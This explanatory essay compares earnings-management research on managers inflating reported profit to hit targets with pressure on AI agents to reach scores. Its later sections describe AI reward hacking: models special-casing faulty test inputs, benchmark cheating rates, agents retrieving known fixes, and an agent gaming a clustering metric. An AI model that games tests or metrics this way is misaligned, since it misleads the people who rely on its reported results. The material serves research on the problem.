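# What earnings management research suggests about target pressure on AI agents

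## Earnings, targets and auditors: the terms and a small set of accounts

Earnings management is the accounting term for choices managers make, in reporting or in running a business, to move reported profit toward a number they want. Researchers have studied the practice for four decades, mostly in American listed companies. AI agents are AI models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. They now work toward revenue, profit and test-score targets too, and experimenters have begun to record what they do when they can't reach a target honestly. In both cases, the question is what happens to a reported number when other people use it to judge the work of the manager or agent reporting it.

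Much depends on how much room the reporter has. Company accounts leave a good deal, because profit is not a count of money.

### Profit and cash in a small firm

An invented firm sells lamps. In one year it buys 1,000 lamps at $60 each and pays the supplier $60,000 in cash. It delivers 800 of them to shops at $100 each, all on credit. By December 31 the shops have paid $50,000 and still owe $30,000. The firm also pays $30,000 in cash for wages and rent, so it ends the year with $40,000 less cash than it started with.

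The firm's accountant will report a $2,000 profit, not a $40,000 loss. Profit is the revenue a firm earned in a period minus the costs of earning it, regardless of when the cash moves. The firm earned its revenue on delivery, so the full $80,000 counts this year, including the $30,000 that the shops have yet to pay. The 200 unsold lamps stay in the accounts as stock, an asset recorded at the $12,000 they cost, and become an expense only when someone buys them. The 800 lamps sold cost $48,000, which leaves the $2,000 profit after wages and rent.

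Some shops will never pay, though, and the firm has to estimate how much it will lose before it knows the actual amount. Suppose experience in the lamp trade supports any estimate from 4 to 10 percent of the money owed.

| | Bad debts at 10 percent | Bad debts at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from 800 lamps | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of those lamps | −$48,000 | −$48,000 |
| Wages and rent | −$30,000 | −$30,000 |
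| Expected bad debts on $30,000 | −$3,000 | −$1,500 |
| **Profit or loss** | **−$1,000** | **+$500** |
| Change in cash | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |

The goods in the warehouse and the cash in the bank are the same in both columns. Any estimate below about 6.7 percent produces a profit. An honest manager could choose an estimate above or below that figure, and so could a manager who started from zero profit and worked backwards.

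The gap between profit and cash consists of accruals, the parts of profit that the firm has not yet received or paid in cash. At the 10 percent estimate, they come to $39,000: the $30,000 owed, plus $12,000 of stock, less the $3,000 set aside for bad debts. A firm that sets aside only $1,500 reports $1,500 more profit this year, but if the shops do default on $3,000, it must book the other $1,500 as a cost next year. Dechow and Schrand (2004) write in *Earnings Quality* that managing accruals changes only the timing of earnings, so an overstatement now means an understatement later.

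Reporting only cash would remove the estimates, but it would also make the accounts less informative. Dechow and Schrand describe a company that buys stock for $90 in one period and sells it for $120 in the next. Its cash flow is −$90 and then +$120, while its profit is $0 and then $30, which describes how the business did much better. In their figures for 56,940 company-years between 1987 and 2002, profit also carried over into the next year somewhat more reliably than operating cash flow did (a persistence of 0.71 against 0.65, where 1 would mean that it carried over in full). But the part of profit that rests on estimates is less likely to last. They cite work by Richard Sloan in which 85.5 cents of each dollar of profit backed by cash lasted into the following year, compared with 76.5 cents of each dollar that came from accruals.

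Large companies face the lamp seller's problem with larger sums. Lev (2003), in *Corporate Earnings*, describes Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications equipment maker that booked $192 million of bad-debt expense for the quarter ending in March 2002, down from $705 million in the same quarter a year earlier, even though the outlook for telecommunications firms had worsened. Lucent replied that its reserves complied fully with accounting rules. An outsider had reason to suspect the figure but no way to check it. Lev argues more broadly that only time settles such questions. Accountants in 2011 could say exactly which of a company's 2001 customers had paid, but by then no investor would care.

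Managers have much more discretion over some lines of the accounts than others. Dechow and Schrand rate it high for money owed by customers, stock, buildings and equipment, and pensions, where managers must forecast, and low for money owed to suppliers and long-term debt, where a contract fixes the amount. *The Attenuating Effect of Intelligent Agents and Agent Autonomy*, an experimental paper on software assistants in accounting, lists three ways a manager can change reported earnings: choosing between permitted accounting methods, adjusting estimates, and timing genuine transactions. The lamp firm could change the timing of its sales without touching its bad-debt figure. If it sells 50 more lamps for cash at $85 in the final week of December, instead of waiting for January customers at $100, it adds $1,250 of profit and turns the $1,000 loss into a $250 gain. Every entry in the accounts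 would be true, but the firm would give up the extra $750 it would have earned by waiting. Researchers call this real activities management.

### From legal discretion to fraud

Definitions of earnings management differ in ways that matter for anyone applying the idea outside companies. The three here all depend on the manager's purpose, which the accounts do not record. Dechow and Schrand quote two that most researchers use. Katherine Schipper (1989) defines earnings management as "purposeful intervention in the external financial reporting process" for private gain. Paul Healy and James Wahlen (1999) add the structuring of transactions, and require that managers intend either to mislead someone about the company's performance or to influence a contract that depends on the accounts. Rosenzweig and Fischer (1994), in *Is Managing Earnings Ethically Acceptable?*, count any action meant to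 change a unit's current profit without a matching change in its long-run profitability.

Accounting choices can be placed on a single scale of honesty. At one end, the lamp firm's manager expects 5 percent of the debts to go bad and books 5 percent, using discretion that accounting rules grant on purpose. Further along, the manager privately expects 9 percent but books 5 because that keeps reported earnings above zero. An outsider could still defend that estimate, but it misleads everyone who reads it. At the far end, the manager invents the sale. According to Lev, the disk-drive maker MiniScribe did this in 1987, when it packed bricks, shipped them to distributors as disk drives and recorded $4.3 million in sales. When the bricks came back, it added their supposed cost to its inventory.

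Nobody disputes that the bricks were fraud. The manager who expects 9 and books 5 is a harder case, because the answer depends on which definition of fraud applies. According to the accounting scholars Patricia Dechow and Douglas Skinner, as reported in Sack's reference entry *Earnings Management*, fraud breaks the accounting rules and earnings management stays within them, though both involve an intent to distort. By that test the manager is arguably on the lawful side. The Treadway Commission, a US inquiry into fraudulent reporting in the 1980s, defined fraud more broadly. *The Ethics of Earnings Management* (Grasso, Tilley and White, 2009) quotes its definition, which covers any "intentional or reckless conduct" that leaves accounts materially misleading. Under that definition, the manager's entry looks like fraud if $1,500 matters to the readers of the lamp firm's accounts.

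Dechow and Skinner give a harder example, summarised by Becker (2003), of a software company that owes its customers future support. The company defers part of each sale and recognises that revenue over later periods, which is ordinary accounting but also makes profit steadier than cash flow. If this counts as earnings management when the managers wanted steady profit in order to hit a forecast, then one company could be guilty of it while another with identical books is not.

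Practitioners disagree about the ethics of earnings management as much as scholars do about its definition. William Bruns and Kenneth Merchant put a set of scenarios to readers of the *Harvard Business Review* and, as Grasso and colleagues recount, found no consensus that any of them was wholly ethical or wholly unethical. Respondents tended to forgive changes to the business more readily than changes to the books, although the discounted lamps cost the owners money and the bad-debt entry costs them nothing directly. Some writers defend the practice. Thomas McKee defines it as reasonable and legal decision-making aimed at stable, predictable results, which excludes the illegal end of the scale.

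Disapproval does not seem to restrain people much either. In *The Naughty List or the Nice List?* (Hamilton, Hirsch and colleagues, 2018), 122 managers of listed companies made decisions for a hypothetical firm. When the firm was about to miss analysts' forecasts and nobody outside would learn of the adjustment, about 90 percent raised its earnings. Yet the managers rated earnings management 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (not morally right) to 8 (morally right). They risked nothing real because the firm was hypothetical, so the 90 percent does not show how often real companies manage earnings. Opinions on that differ too. *Earnings management* (Dechow and Skinner, 2000) describes regulators and practitioners who see a pervasive problem and academics who doubt it.

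Enforcement cases and auditors' recollections show different kinds of earnings management. Dechow and Schrand reviewed the accounting cases of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and found overstated revenue in 70 percent of 294 companies. They compare this with a survey of 253 experienced auditors, who recalled 515 attempts at earnings management. Of these, 269 concerned expenses and losses, often through reserves such as those for bad debts, and only 114 concerned revenue or other gains. A likely reason for the difference is that an invented sale leaves evidence, as Lev notes, while a biased estimate looks much like an honest mistake. Enforcement records therefore undercount biased estimates, which fall in the middle of the scale.

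### Targets and the people who check them

A target is a number that a manager or agent is expected to reach. Three targets recur in research on companies: zero profit, last year's profit, and the forecast published by analysts who follow the stock. A company meets or beats a target when it reports a result equal to or slightly above it. Suppose the lamp firm earned $400 last year and an analyst has forecast $500. If the firm estimates bad debts at 5 percent, it clears all three targets with that one entry. If it estimates them at 10 percent, it misses all three.

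For a firm with $80,000 of sales, a $500 profit and a $1,000 loss differ little economically, but readers of the accounts don't treat them as similar. *Earnings Management in the Aftermath of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity Disappearance* explains this with prospect theory, the psychological finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and zero is an obvious one. The same paper covers bunching, a surplus of results just above a target. Bunching just above zero faded among US firms after 2002. Stock markets can react just as sharply to missed forecasts. In his speech *The "Numbers Game"*, Levitt (1998), then the SEC's chairman, described a major US company that missed its number by one penny and lost more than six percent of its stock value in a day.

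Analysts sometimes push executives to meet forecasts too. In *Misreporting Results* (1998), an article in the trade magazine CFO, a finance chief describes an analyst being warned that the quarter might come in one to three cents short. Instead of lowering the forecast, the analyst answered that the executive was bright enough to "move the numbers around and make it."

An audit is an examination of a company's accounts by an external auditor, an accountant from an outside firm. The auditor examines the records, tests the estimates and gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the rules in every respect important enough to influence a reasonable reader. At the lamp firm, an auditor could confirm the $30,000 with the shops, count the 200 lamps and compare the 5 percent estimate with past defaults. The auditor would find the estimate within the range but would have no record of what the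 manager really expected.

A company pays its own auditor. As a result, Levitt said, auditors want to keep their clients and feel pressure not to stand in the way.

After the collapse of Enron, WorldCom and others, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act requires a company's management to vouch for the accuracy of its financial reports and the controls behind them, and to disclose any material weakness in those controls. It also added rules on auditor independence, meant to stop auditors from sacrificing audit quality for consulting fees.

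### What an AI agent has in common with a manager

Accounting researchers first studied AI agents as assistants. *The Attenuating Effect of Intelligent Agents and Agent Autonomy* reports an experiment in which 146 experienced managers each chose an estimate of future expenses, such as bad debts or warranty costs, to submit, while an agent gathered the supporting evidence. Managers were told that the agent was either a person or software, and it either followed directions predictably or might deviate from them. They reported less aggressively with software than with a human assistant, and less aggressively with the predictable agent than with the autonomous one. The data best fitted the explanation that managers who felt in charge of the assistant found it harder to shift responsibility onto it.

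A developer may tell an AI coding agent to make every test in a suite pass. An agent that runs an online shop may have a monthly revenue target, and a trading agent may have a target rate of return. Each of these agents takes many steps and then reports how well it did.

Findings about managers apply to such an agent only if it has a number to reach, discretion over that number, and something that rewards reaching it. The discretion can be in the report or in the underlying work. A shop agent whose sales figure comes straight from the payment processor cannot misstate revenue, but it can still discount heavily on the last day of the month, as the lamp firm did. A manager has a bonus, a stock price and a job to consider. An agent has none of these, and we need evidence, rather than an analogy with managers, to tell whether its training or instructions have the same effect.

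Lastly, the checker must see less than the reporter does. This mattered a great deal in Hamilton and colleagues' study, where the share of managers who raised earnings to reach the forecast fell from about 90 percent to 47 percent when they were told that doing so would put the company on a public watch list of aggressive reporters, with the risk of an SEC investigation. Agents may differ from managers most here, because software can log every action an agent takes, and no auditor has ever had such a record of a finance chief's year. But a log narrows this gap in information only if somebody reads it, and a person who assigns a long task to an agent will often read little beyond the closing summary.

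## How a numeric target creates a reason to misreport

A small model is enough to work out which managers will inflate a number to reach a target. Call the true result x, the report r and the target T. The manager gets a reward J only if r is at least T. J could be a bonus, but it could also be keeping a job or avoiding a scolding. Misreporting carries a penalty of (k/2)(r − x)², where k sets how quickly the penalty grows. The penalty stands for the work of finding an adjustment, the risk of discovery, the profit borrowed from next year and any guilt. Because of the square, doubling the exaggeration quadruples the penalty.

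### A reward that starts at a cutoff

A manager whose true result is already at T or above has the reward and reports honestly. A manager who falls short has only two reports worth considering. Reporting x costs nothing and earns nothing. Reporting exactly T earns J and costs (k/2)(T − x)². Any report in between has a cost and no reward, and any report above T costs more for the same reward. So the manager inflates when J is at least (k/2)(T − x)², which rearranges to

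T − x ≤ √(2J/k).

If T = 100, J = 8 and k = 1, the right-hand side is √16, or 4, so managers inflate when their true result is at most four points below the target. True results of 96, 97, 98 and 99 all become reports of 100. At 96 the cost is 8, the same as the reward, so the manager breaks even and inflates, assuming that managers who break even do so. At 95 the cost would be 12.5, more than the reward, so the manager reports 95. The reports therefore bunch at 100, with none from 96 to 99.

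The manager at 95 isn't necessarily more honest than the manager at 97, and they could be the same person in different years. A larger reward widens the range of results that managers inflate, but J has to quadruple, from 8 to 32, to double that range from four points to eight. If the target rises to 110, the managers at 96 to 99 report honestly and those at 106 to 109 have a reason to inflate instead. In this model, nobody misreports when the target is far out of everyone's reach.

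That last result depends on the cost of misreporting rising with the size of the lie. If every false report had the same cost, and the reward exceeded it, a manager with a true result of 40 would report 100 as readily as one with 99. A rising cost is a reasonable assumption for companies, because large lies are usually harder for a finance chief to hide than small ones. But an AI agent that writes the summary of its own work may need no more effort to report a big false number than a small one. Pass/fail rewards in AI training have a cutoff, as J does, but researchers would need to measure whether distance from the target restrains an agent.

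### Straight-line pay

Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argued that companies should stop tying pay to targets. In one of his examples, managers at a heavy equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time for their bonuses. Workers then finished the machines in a warehouse near the customer, at a cost that lowered the company's profit. Jensen proposed pay that rises in a straight line with performance, and claimed that such formulas "provide no incentives to lie."

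Suppose the firm pays a manager b for every point reported. If the true result is x and the manager reports r, one more point of exaggeration earns b and adds about k(r − x) to the cost of misreporting. The manager therefore exaggerates until the two are equal, at r − x = b/k. With b = 2 and k = 1, every manager adds two points to the true result.

| True result | Report with a cutoff at 100 | Report with pay of 2 per point |
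|---|---|---|
| 94 | 94 | 96 |
| 95 | 95 | 97 |
| 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 97 | 100 | 99 |
| 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 99 | 100 | 101 |
| 100 | 100 | 102 |
| 101 | 101 | 103 |

Reports no longer pile up at 100, but now every report is false. With one manager at each whole number from 90 to 105, the cutoff adds 10 points of inflation in total and the straight line adds 32. The comparison is uneven, though, because the straight line pays much more. At 2 per point, a result of 100 earns 200, while the cutoff bonus is only 8. If the firm spreads the same 8 evenly over 100 points, it pays 0.08 per point, and each manager adds only 0.08 points. Which scheme produces more inflation therefore depends on how steep the line is.

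Jensen concedes much of this later in the paper. He writes that pay still rises with reported performance, so dishonest managers may still lie about their numbers, and companies still need good controls and high penalties. His abstract therefore claims too much, but straight-line pay still has two advantages. If managers face similar costs, an owner can subtract two points from every report and recover the true figure. With a cutoff, the owner can't tell whether a reported 100 was really 96 or 99. Straight-line pay also doesn't depend on the target, so managers gain nothing by arguing for an easy one. Jensen describes a sales executive at a beverage company who deliberately forecast too little demand in order to beat the forecast. The company believed the forecast, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product for the holiday season.

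Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, tested Jensen's claim on 158 students in Canada. The students made words from sets of letters in seven one-minute rounds and reported their own scores. One group earned $0.40 per word. A second earned $3.60 for each round in which they made at least nine words, which is what nine words would have earned the first group. A third earned $3.60 for each round in which they finished at or above the 85th percentile of their session. The students handed in their workbooks without names, but each student's last puzzle had a different set of letters, which let the experimenters match workbooks to reports.

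| | Per word | Target of nine | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words per student | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| Words falsely claimed per student | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Students who overclaimed at least once | 33% | 54% | 32% |

Students with the target were also more likely to cheat the closer they came to nine words, as the threshold model predicts. At these rates of pay, Jensen was right that a target leads to more cheating than straight-line pay, but wrong that straight-line pay removes the incentive to cheat. One student in the per-word group overclaimed by 38 words, almost half of that group's total. Students with the target had much less reason to overclaim by that much, because words beyond nine earned nothing extra. Cadsby and colleagues ran each pay scheme in a single session, so something particular to one session could explain part of the difference in cheating.

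### Bonus plans with floors, caps and goals

Few executives have pay that rises at a constant rate with performance. According to *Recognition Rules and Accounting-Based Compensation* (Bonham, 2019), bonuses tend to start only above a minimum, rise with performance for a while and often stop at a cap. A cap can make reported results cluster at one value even without a jump in pay. If the firm pays 2 per point up to 100 and nothing for further points, managers with true results of 98, 99 and 100 all report 100, because reporting a higher number would earn them nothing more.

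Floors and caps also give managers a reason to understate profit. A manager far below the floor will get no bonus this year, so reporting a bigger loss doesn't reduce their pay now and makes next year's bonus easier to earn. Accountants call this taking a bath. A manager above the cap can likewise save surplus profit for later. Jensen suspects that Chrysler dealers who saw they would miss their April 2001 sales target did something similar by holding sales back for May. Chrysler was paying them $150 per vehicle if they sold just under the monthly target, $250 if they reached it and $500 if they beat it by more than 10 percent. Its sales fell 18 percent in April.

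Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (published in a journal in 1985), looked for these patterns in the bonus plans of 94 large American industrial companies. Standard Oil of California, for example, could pay out two percent of the income it earned above six percent of its capital. Healy predicted that managers would use accruals to raise profit between the floor and the cap and lower it outside that range. Accruals from changes in inventory fit the prediction, raising profit in 80 percent of company-years between the two limits, compared with 59 percent below the floor and 69 percent above the cap.

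Healy's evidence was weaker for floors than for caps. In plans with only a floor, total accruals were negative about as often below the floor (62 percent) as above it (64 percent), although they were lower on average below it. Healy also noted that his method was biased, because he used reported profit to decide which companies were below the floor, and companies whose accruals were negative for ordinary reasons were more likely to land there. For caps, he had a better test that compared companies with similar cash flow. In nine of ten such groups, companies that had passed their cap reported lower accruals than companies without a cap.

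*Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* reports that Holthausen and colleagues (1995) could not replicate all of Healy's findings, and that Gaver and colleagues (1995) found that managers smoothed profit instead of taking baths. Bonus plans probably affect accruals, but Healy's account of what managers do in a bad year is uncertain.

Boards now write explicit goals into many executives' contracts, which allows a more direct test. Bennett, Bettis and colleagues (2017), in *Compensation goals and firm performance*, found that far more companies narrowly beat these goals than narrowly missed them. An earlier draft (2016) used data on 5,810 grants of cash, stock or options from 974 companies. A typical contract has a threshold, below which the executive may get nothing, and a higher target. Pay usually jumps at the threshold, and results clustered just above it, as the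 cutoff model predicts. Results also clustered just above the target, where pay usually does not jump.

The draft has several explanations for the second cluster. It appeared in contracts where pay rose more slowly beyond the target, which resembles the cap example. Boards also tended to set higher targets after better results, so a chief executive had a reason not to beat this year's target by much. Missing the target was associated with a rise of 1.5 percentage points in the yearly chance of being forced out, more than double the usual rate, although the estimate comes from only 31 forced departures. In the model, J includes the chief executive's job.

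*Compensation Goals and Firm Performance* (Gopalan, 2017), a summary by one of the researchers, describes how companies met their goals. Those just above a goal for earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) had much higher accruals than those just below it. Those just above a profit goal spent less on research, sales and administration. The researchers could not observe effort, however, and executives close to a goal may simply work harder. They found no cluster at goals that depended on beating other companies. An executive can't aim for a small margin over rivals who have not yet reported, just as the students paid by ranking could not tell how many words they needed.

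Gopalan advises boards to tie pay to several measures, because a manager will struggle to narrowly beat all of them at once. The evidence for this is mixed. One of the draft's tests showed a clearer jump in contracts with a single measure, but its regression showed slightly stronger clustering around goals in contracts with several.

### What investors reward

The stock market also rewards companies for meeting forecasts. In *The rewards to meeting or beating earnings expectations*, Bartov, Givoly and Hayn compared companies whose earnings differed by similar amounts from analysts' forecasts at the start of the quarter. Those that met or beat the latest forecasts had higher returns. Suppose two companies each earn 48 cents a share after analysts forecast 50 at the start of the quarter. If analysts have since lowered their forecast to 47 for only one of them, that company's shares will tend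 to do better.

The premium was only somewhat smaller when a company had probably managed its earnings or persuaded analysts to lower their forecasts. Investors may have had good reason to pay it, because it predicted future performance almost as well in these suspect cases as in the others. Douglas Skinner and Richard Sloan (2002) found that growth stocks, whose prices depend on high expectations of future profit, fell much further after missing a forecast than they rose after beating one by the same amount.

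Managers may keep inflating earnings even after investors understand what they are doing. Jeremy Stein explained why in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989). In his model, managers care about today's share price, and investors use current earnings to predict later ones. Managers can secretly raise current earnings, for example by putting off worthwhile investments, but doing so reduces future earnings by more.

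Suppose the managers in the straight-line example care about the share price instead of pay, so each adds two points. Investors know this and subtract two points from every report. A company with a true result of 97 reports 99, and investors correctly value it at 97. But if its manager honestly reported 97, investors would value it at 95, because they cannot tell that this report is not padded. The manager therefore adds the two points as well. Every company bears the cost of inflating its report, and none gets a higher valuation.

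Readers who expect inflated figures and correct for them therefore do not remove the reason to inflate. To remove it, they would have to observe the inflation directly, or someone would have to make inflating harder or penalize it more.

### People who just miss a goal

People will lie about reaching a number even when no money depends on it. Cadsby and colleagues modelled their study on a laboratory experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, reported in *Goal setting as a motivator of unethical behavior* (2004). In the same kind of word game, the experimenters told some participants to do their best, gave others a goal with no money attached, and paid a third group for reaching the goal. They told participants that nobody could match the reports to the workbooks, but they later matched them themselves.

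In a prepublication version of the study quoted by Jensen, people close to the goal lied about their performance 34.8 percent of the time when the goal was unpaid and 48 percent when it was paid. People in similar circumstances who had only been told to do their best lied 14.8 percent of the time. The unpaid goal alone accounts for 20 of the 33 percentage points between the lowest and highest rates. Schweitzer and colleagues found the link between goals and cheating particularly strong when people fell just short, as we would expect if people are more reluctant to tell larger lies.

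Sales staff seem to value goals for their own sake too. In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu (2021) studied small retail teams whose commission rate rose at certain levels of sales. The teams' sales bunched at those levels, even though the higher rate gave them a reason to keep selling. Kuhn and Yu argue that the teams had adopted the levels as shared goals and took symbolic satisfaction in reaching them.

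Jensen saw that such findings weaken his remedy. A company whose pay rises in a straight line with performance will still get some false reports if it announces targets. AI agents earn no wages, so goals with no pay attached are the closer comparison, though the satisfaction people get from reaching a goal may not carry over to agents.

Management researchers have argued over how much weight to give these results. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues warned that managers set goals too freely and that the side effects are systematic. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the leading goal-setting theorists, replied that the article relied on anecdotes and fell short of good scholarship. Ordóñez and colleagues responded in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), and Latham and Locke discussed what should count as evidence against goal setting in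 *Science and Ethics* (2009).

Defenders of demanding goals can cite a large literature. Jensen quotes a 2001 review in which Locke counted more than 500 studies of goal setting at work, about 90 percent of them with positive results. One survey found an average gain of 16 percent in real organisations. Jensen objected that he could find only one study, by Schweitzer and colleagues, that had tried to measure the effect of goals on unethical behaviour. He argued that demanding goals are worth having only if P* − G > P, where P is performance under straight-line pay, P* is the higher performance under demanding goals, and G is the loss from gaming. He guessed that G is usually too large for this to hold, but admitted that nobody had good statistics on it.

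The experiments show that goals can cause people to overstate their results, but not that organisations lose more from the overstatement than they gain from extra effort. In the study by Cadsby and colleagues, output was not significantly higher under the target than under payment per word, but that is one comparison in a word game.

Locke did not deny that paying people for hitting goals causes trouble. He suggested using goals to motivate and paying for actual performance, or setting several levels of goal, each with its own reward. Jensen thought that several levels would reduce gaming without ending it, but in the threshold model they can increase the number of managers who misreport. If the reward of 8 is split into four rewards of 2, at 85, 90, 95 and 100, managers will inflate whenever they are within two points of the next level. With one manager at each whole number from 81 to 100,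 eight would misreport instead of four, though none by more than two points.

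## Where an AI agent's target pressure comes from

An AI agent has no bonus or job to lose, so if it acts as though it has to reach a number, the pressure must come from something else, such as its training, the instructions for the task, or the person who chose the goal.

### A pass mark in training

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems repeatedly, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. In programming, the grader is often a set of tests. If it runs ten tests and gives 1 to an attempt that passes them all and 0 to any other, this is the cutoff reward of the threshold model, with J equal to 1 and the target at ten tests.

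Suppose the tenth test contains a mistake, so that no correct program can pass it. Out of 100 attempts, 99 are honest programs that pass nine tests. The other includes a line that recognises the tenth test's input and returns the wrong answer that the test expects. The honest programs score 0, the same as if they had passed no tests, and only the cheating program scores 1. If each round of training on these scores doubles the odds of cheating, it rises from 1 percent of attempts to 56 percent in seven rounds. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used to train or grade an AI system without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

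The effect is milder on problems that the model can solve honestly. If 20 attempts pass honestly and one passes by cheating, training makes both kinds more common, and cheats stay at about one in 21 of the passes. Training therefore increases cheating fastest on problems that the model can't solve honestly. Partial credit would make the advantage of cheating much smaller. At a tenth of a point per test, an honest program that passes nine of ten tests would score 0.9, and the cheat would score 1.0.

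Catching cheats helps less than one might expect if a caught cheat scores 0, because an honest failure also scores 0. If a grader catches half of all cheats and gives the rest a score of 1, cheating on an impossible problem still scores 0.5 on average. Cheating would score worse than failing honestly only if the developer gave a caught cheat less than −1.

A grader that checks only test results also penalises a large lie no more than a small one, since a program that recognises all ten inputs scores the same as one that recognises only the tenth and solves the other nine. There is some evidence on whether distance from the target still affects cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes eight models attempting twenty tasks, three times each. More models tended to cheat on tasks at the edge of what they could solve, and the two tasks with no cheating were among those where scores varied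 least. That resembles the managers who inflate earnings only when they are close to the target. But scores also vary little on easy tasks, where an agent has no need to cheat, so the pattern doesn't show that agents refrain from cheating when a target is far away.

### How often agents cheat

Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely by model and benchmark. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Overall, 57.1 percent of its judgments classified the submitted solution as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

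Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are consecutive versions of one model, so the gap between 0 and 76 percent is probably due more to the tasks than to the models. Rates within BAITBENCH also ranged from 16.3 percent on one task family to 82.5 percent on another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling such figures. It recommends that researchers state what they counted as an exploit, whether the agent could inspect the tests, and whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole.

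Even for a single model, how much reward hacking is found depends on whether the definition includes looking up answers as well as tampering with tests. *Coding or Cheating?* concludes from tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. Yet MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor checked 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark. An auditor model judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

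These rates show that agents cheat, but not that pass/fail training is the cause. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model tuned by reinforcement learning. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent and R1-Zero had 13.9 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this suggestive, but R1-Zero also did not have the instruction tuning that DeepSeek-V3 had. The two Claude models at 0 percent had reinforcement learning too. Pass/fail training can favour cheating, but other parts of training seem to matter a great deal.

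Cheating can be common enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete about half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

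Habits learned in training can also spread to other tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) summarises a 2025 experiment by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated ones.

A similar pressure can arise without any change to the model, if the software around it keeps whatever changes raise a score. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe an agent at Amazon that repeatedly adjusted a system for sorting books into groups. The agent's main score measured how alike the books in each group were, and the agent raised it by allowing many more groups. At the finest levels, this left groups of one book each, which score perfectly on similarity but are useless for browsing. The engineers had to restrict the number of levels and add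 another measure.

### Instructions and threats

Researchers who study pressure on agents during use often model it on workplace pressure. *PropensityBench* (2025) sends agents messages about deadlines, financial trouble and competition for computing resources, and increasingly mentions replacing the agent with a more efficient one. *AgentDecept* (2026) includes notices that threaten an agent's eligibility for future work. More than half of its 477 tasks apply pressure less openly, for example through a limit on a service or the behaviour of a tool.

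An agent without a career could still respond to a threat of replacement. One possible explanation is that models learn from human writing, in which people who fear for their jobs sometimes cut corners. A simpler one is that the threat shows how badly the user wants the result, and developers train models to give users what they want. If so, a message about an urgent deadline should have about as much effect as a threat to the agent. Benchmarks that vary the two separately, as PropensityBench does, can test this.

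Much milder instructions can have large effects. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, much like the invented example above. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and let agents write "ABORT" and explain the problem instead. Of agents that worked alone, 7 percent broke the rule. Vaid then added a sentence saying that a submission would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. The sentence contained no threat or request to cheat, but 30 of the 68 lone agents that received it cheated. In a comparison group of 68 team agents that did not receive it and had no earlier work to look at, four cheated.

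Instructions to behave well have had weaker effects in some tests. A rule in BAITBENCH that asked for valid solutions lowered reward hacking by about six percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 8.3 points more often with the rule.

An instruction can also distort a result without containing a target. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to score the business sentiment in transcripts of companies' earnings calls from −1 to 1. They ran the task twice, the second time adding one sentence that said they would use the score to predict stock returns. They then compared the returns of the highest-scoring fifth of companies with those of the lowest-scoring fifth.

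| Monthly gap in returns, highest fifth minus lowest | Purpose not stated | Purpose stated |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 1.069% | 1.552% |
| After the cutoff | 2.239% | 2.269% |

The model's advantage from the extra sentence disappeared after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, which was October 2023. The advantage should have lasted if the sentence had made the model better at reading the transcripts. Cao and colleagues conclude that the model was drawing on what it had already learned about how the stocks performed. They saw this in a test with GPT-5, which writes out its reasoning, on First Republic Bank's transcript from April 2023. GPT-5 described the transcript as cautiously optimistic and scored its sentiment at 0.3 when the prompt didn't state the purpose. When the prompt included the purpose, GPT-5 mentioned the bank's failure on May 1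 in its reasoning and gave a score of −0.55.

The researchers had asked for the sentiment of the business, and anyone who relied on the scores would have overestimated how well sentiment predicts stock prices. The model arguably did nothing wrong, since a person who learns that a score is meant to predict returns might reasonably use everything they know about returns. The same effect appeared when the researchers left out the purpose but asked earlier in the conversation whether sentiment scores predict returns. A long instruction telling the model to find and remove its own hindsight reduced the effect by about 45 percent.

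Cao and colleagues trace the bias to training that rewards answers for being useful to the person who asked. If they are right, pressure from the instruction is hard to separate from pressure from training, because training gives the model its tendency to pursue the goal the instruction sets.

### The person who sets the goal

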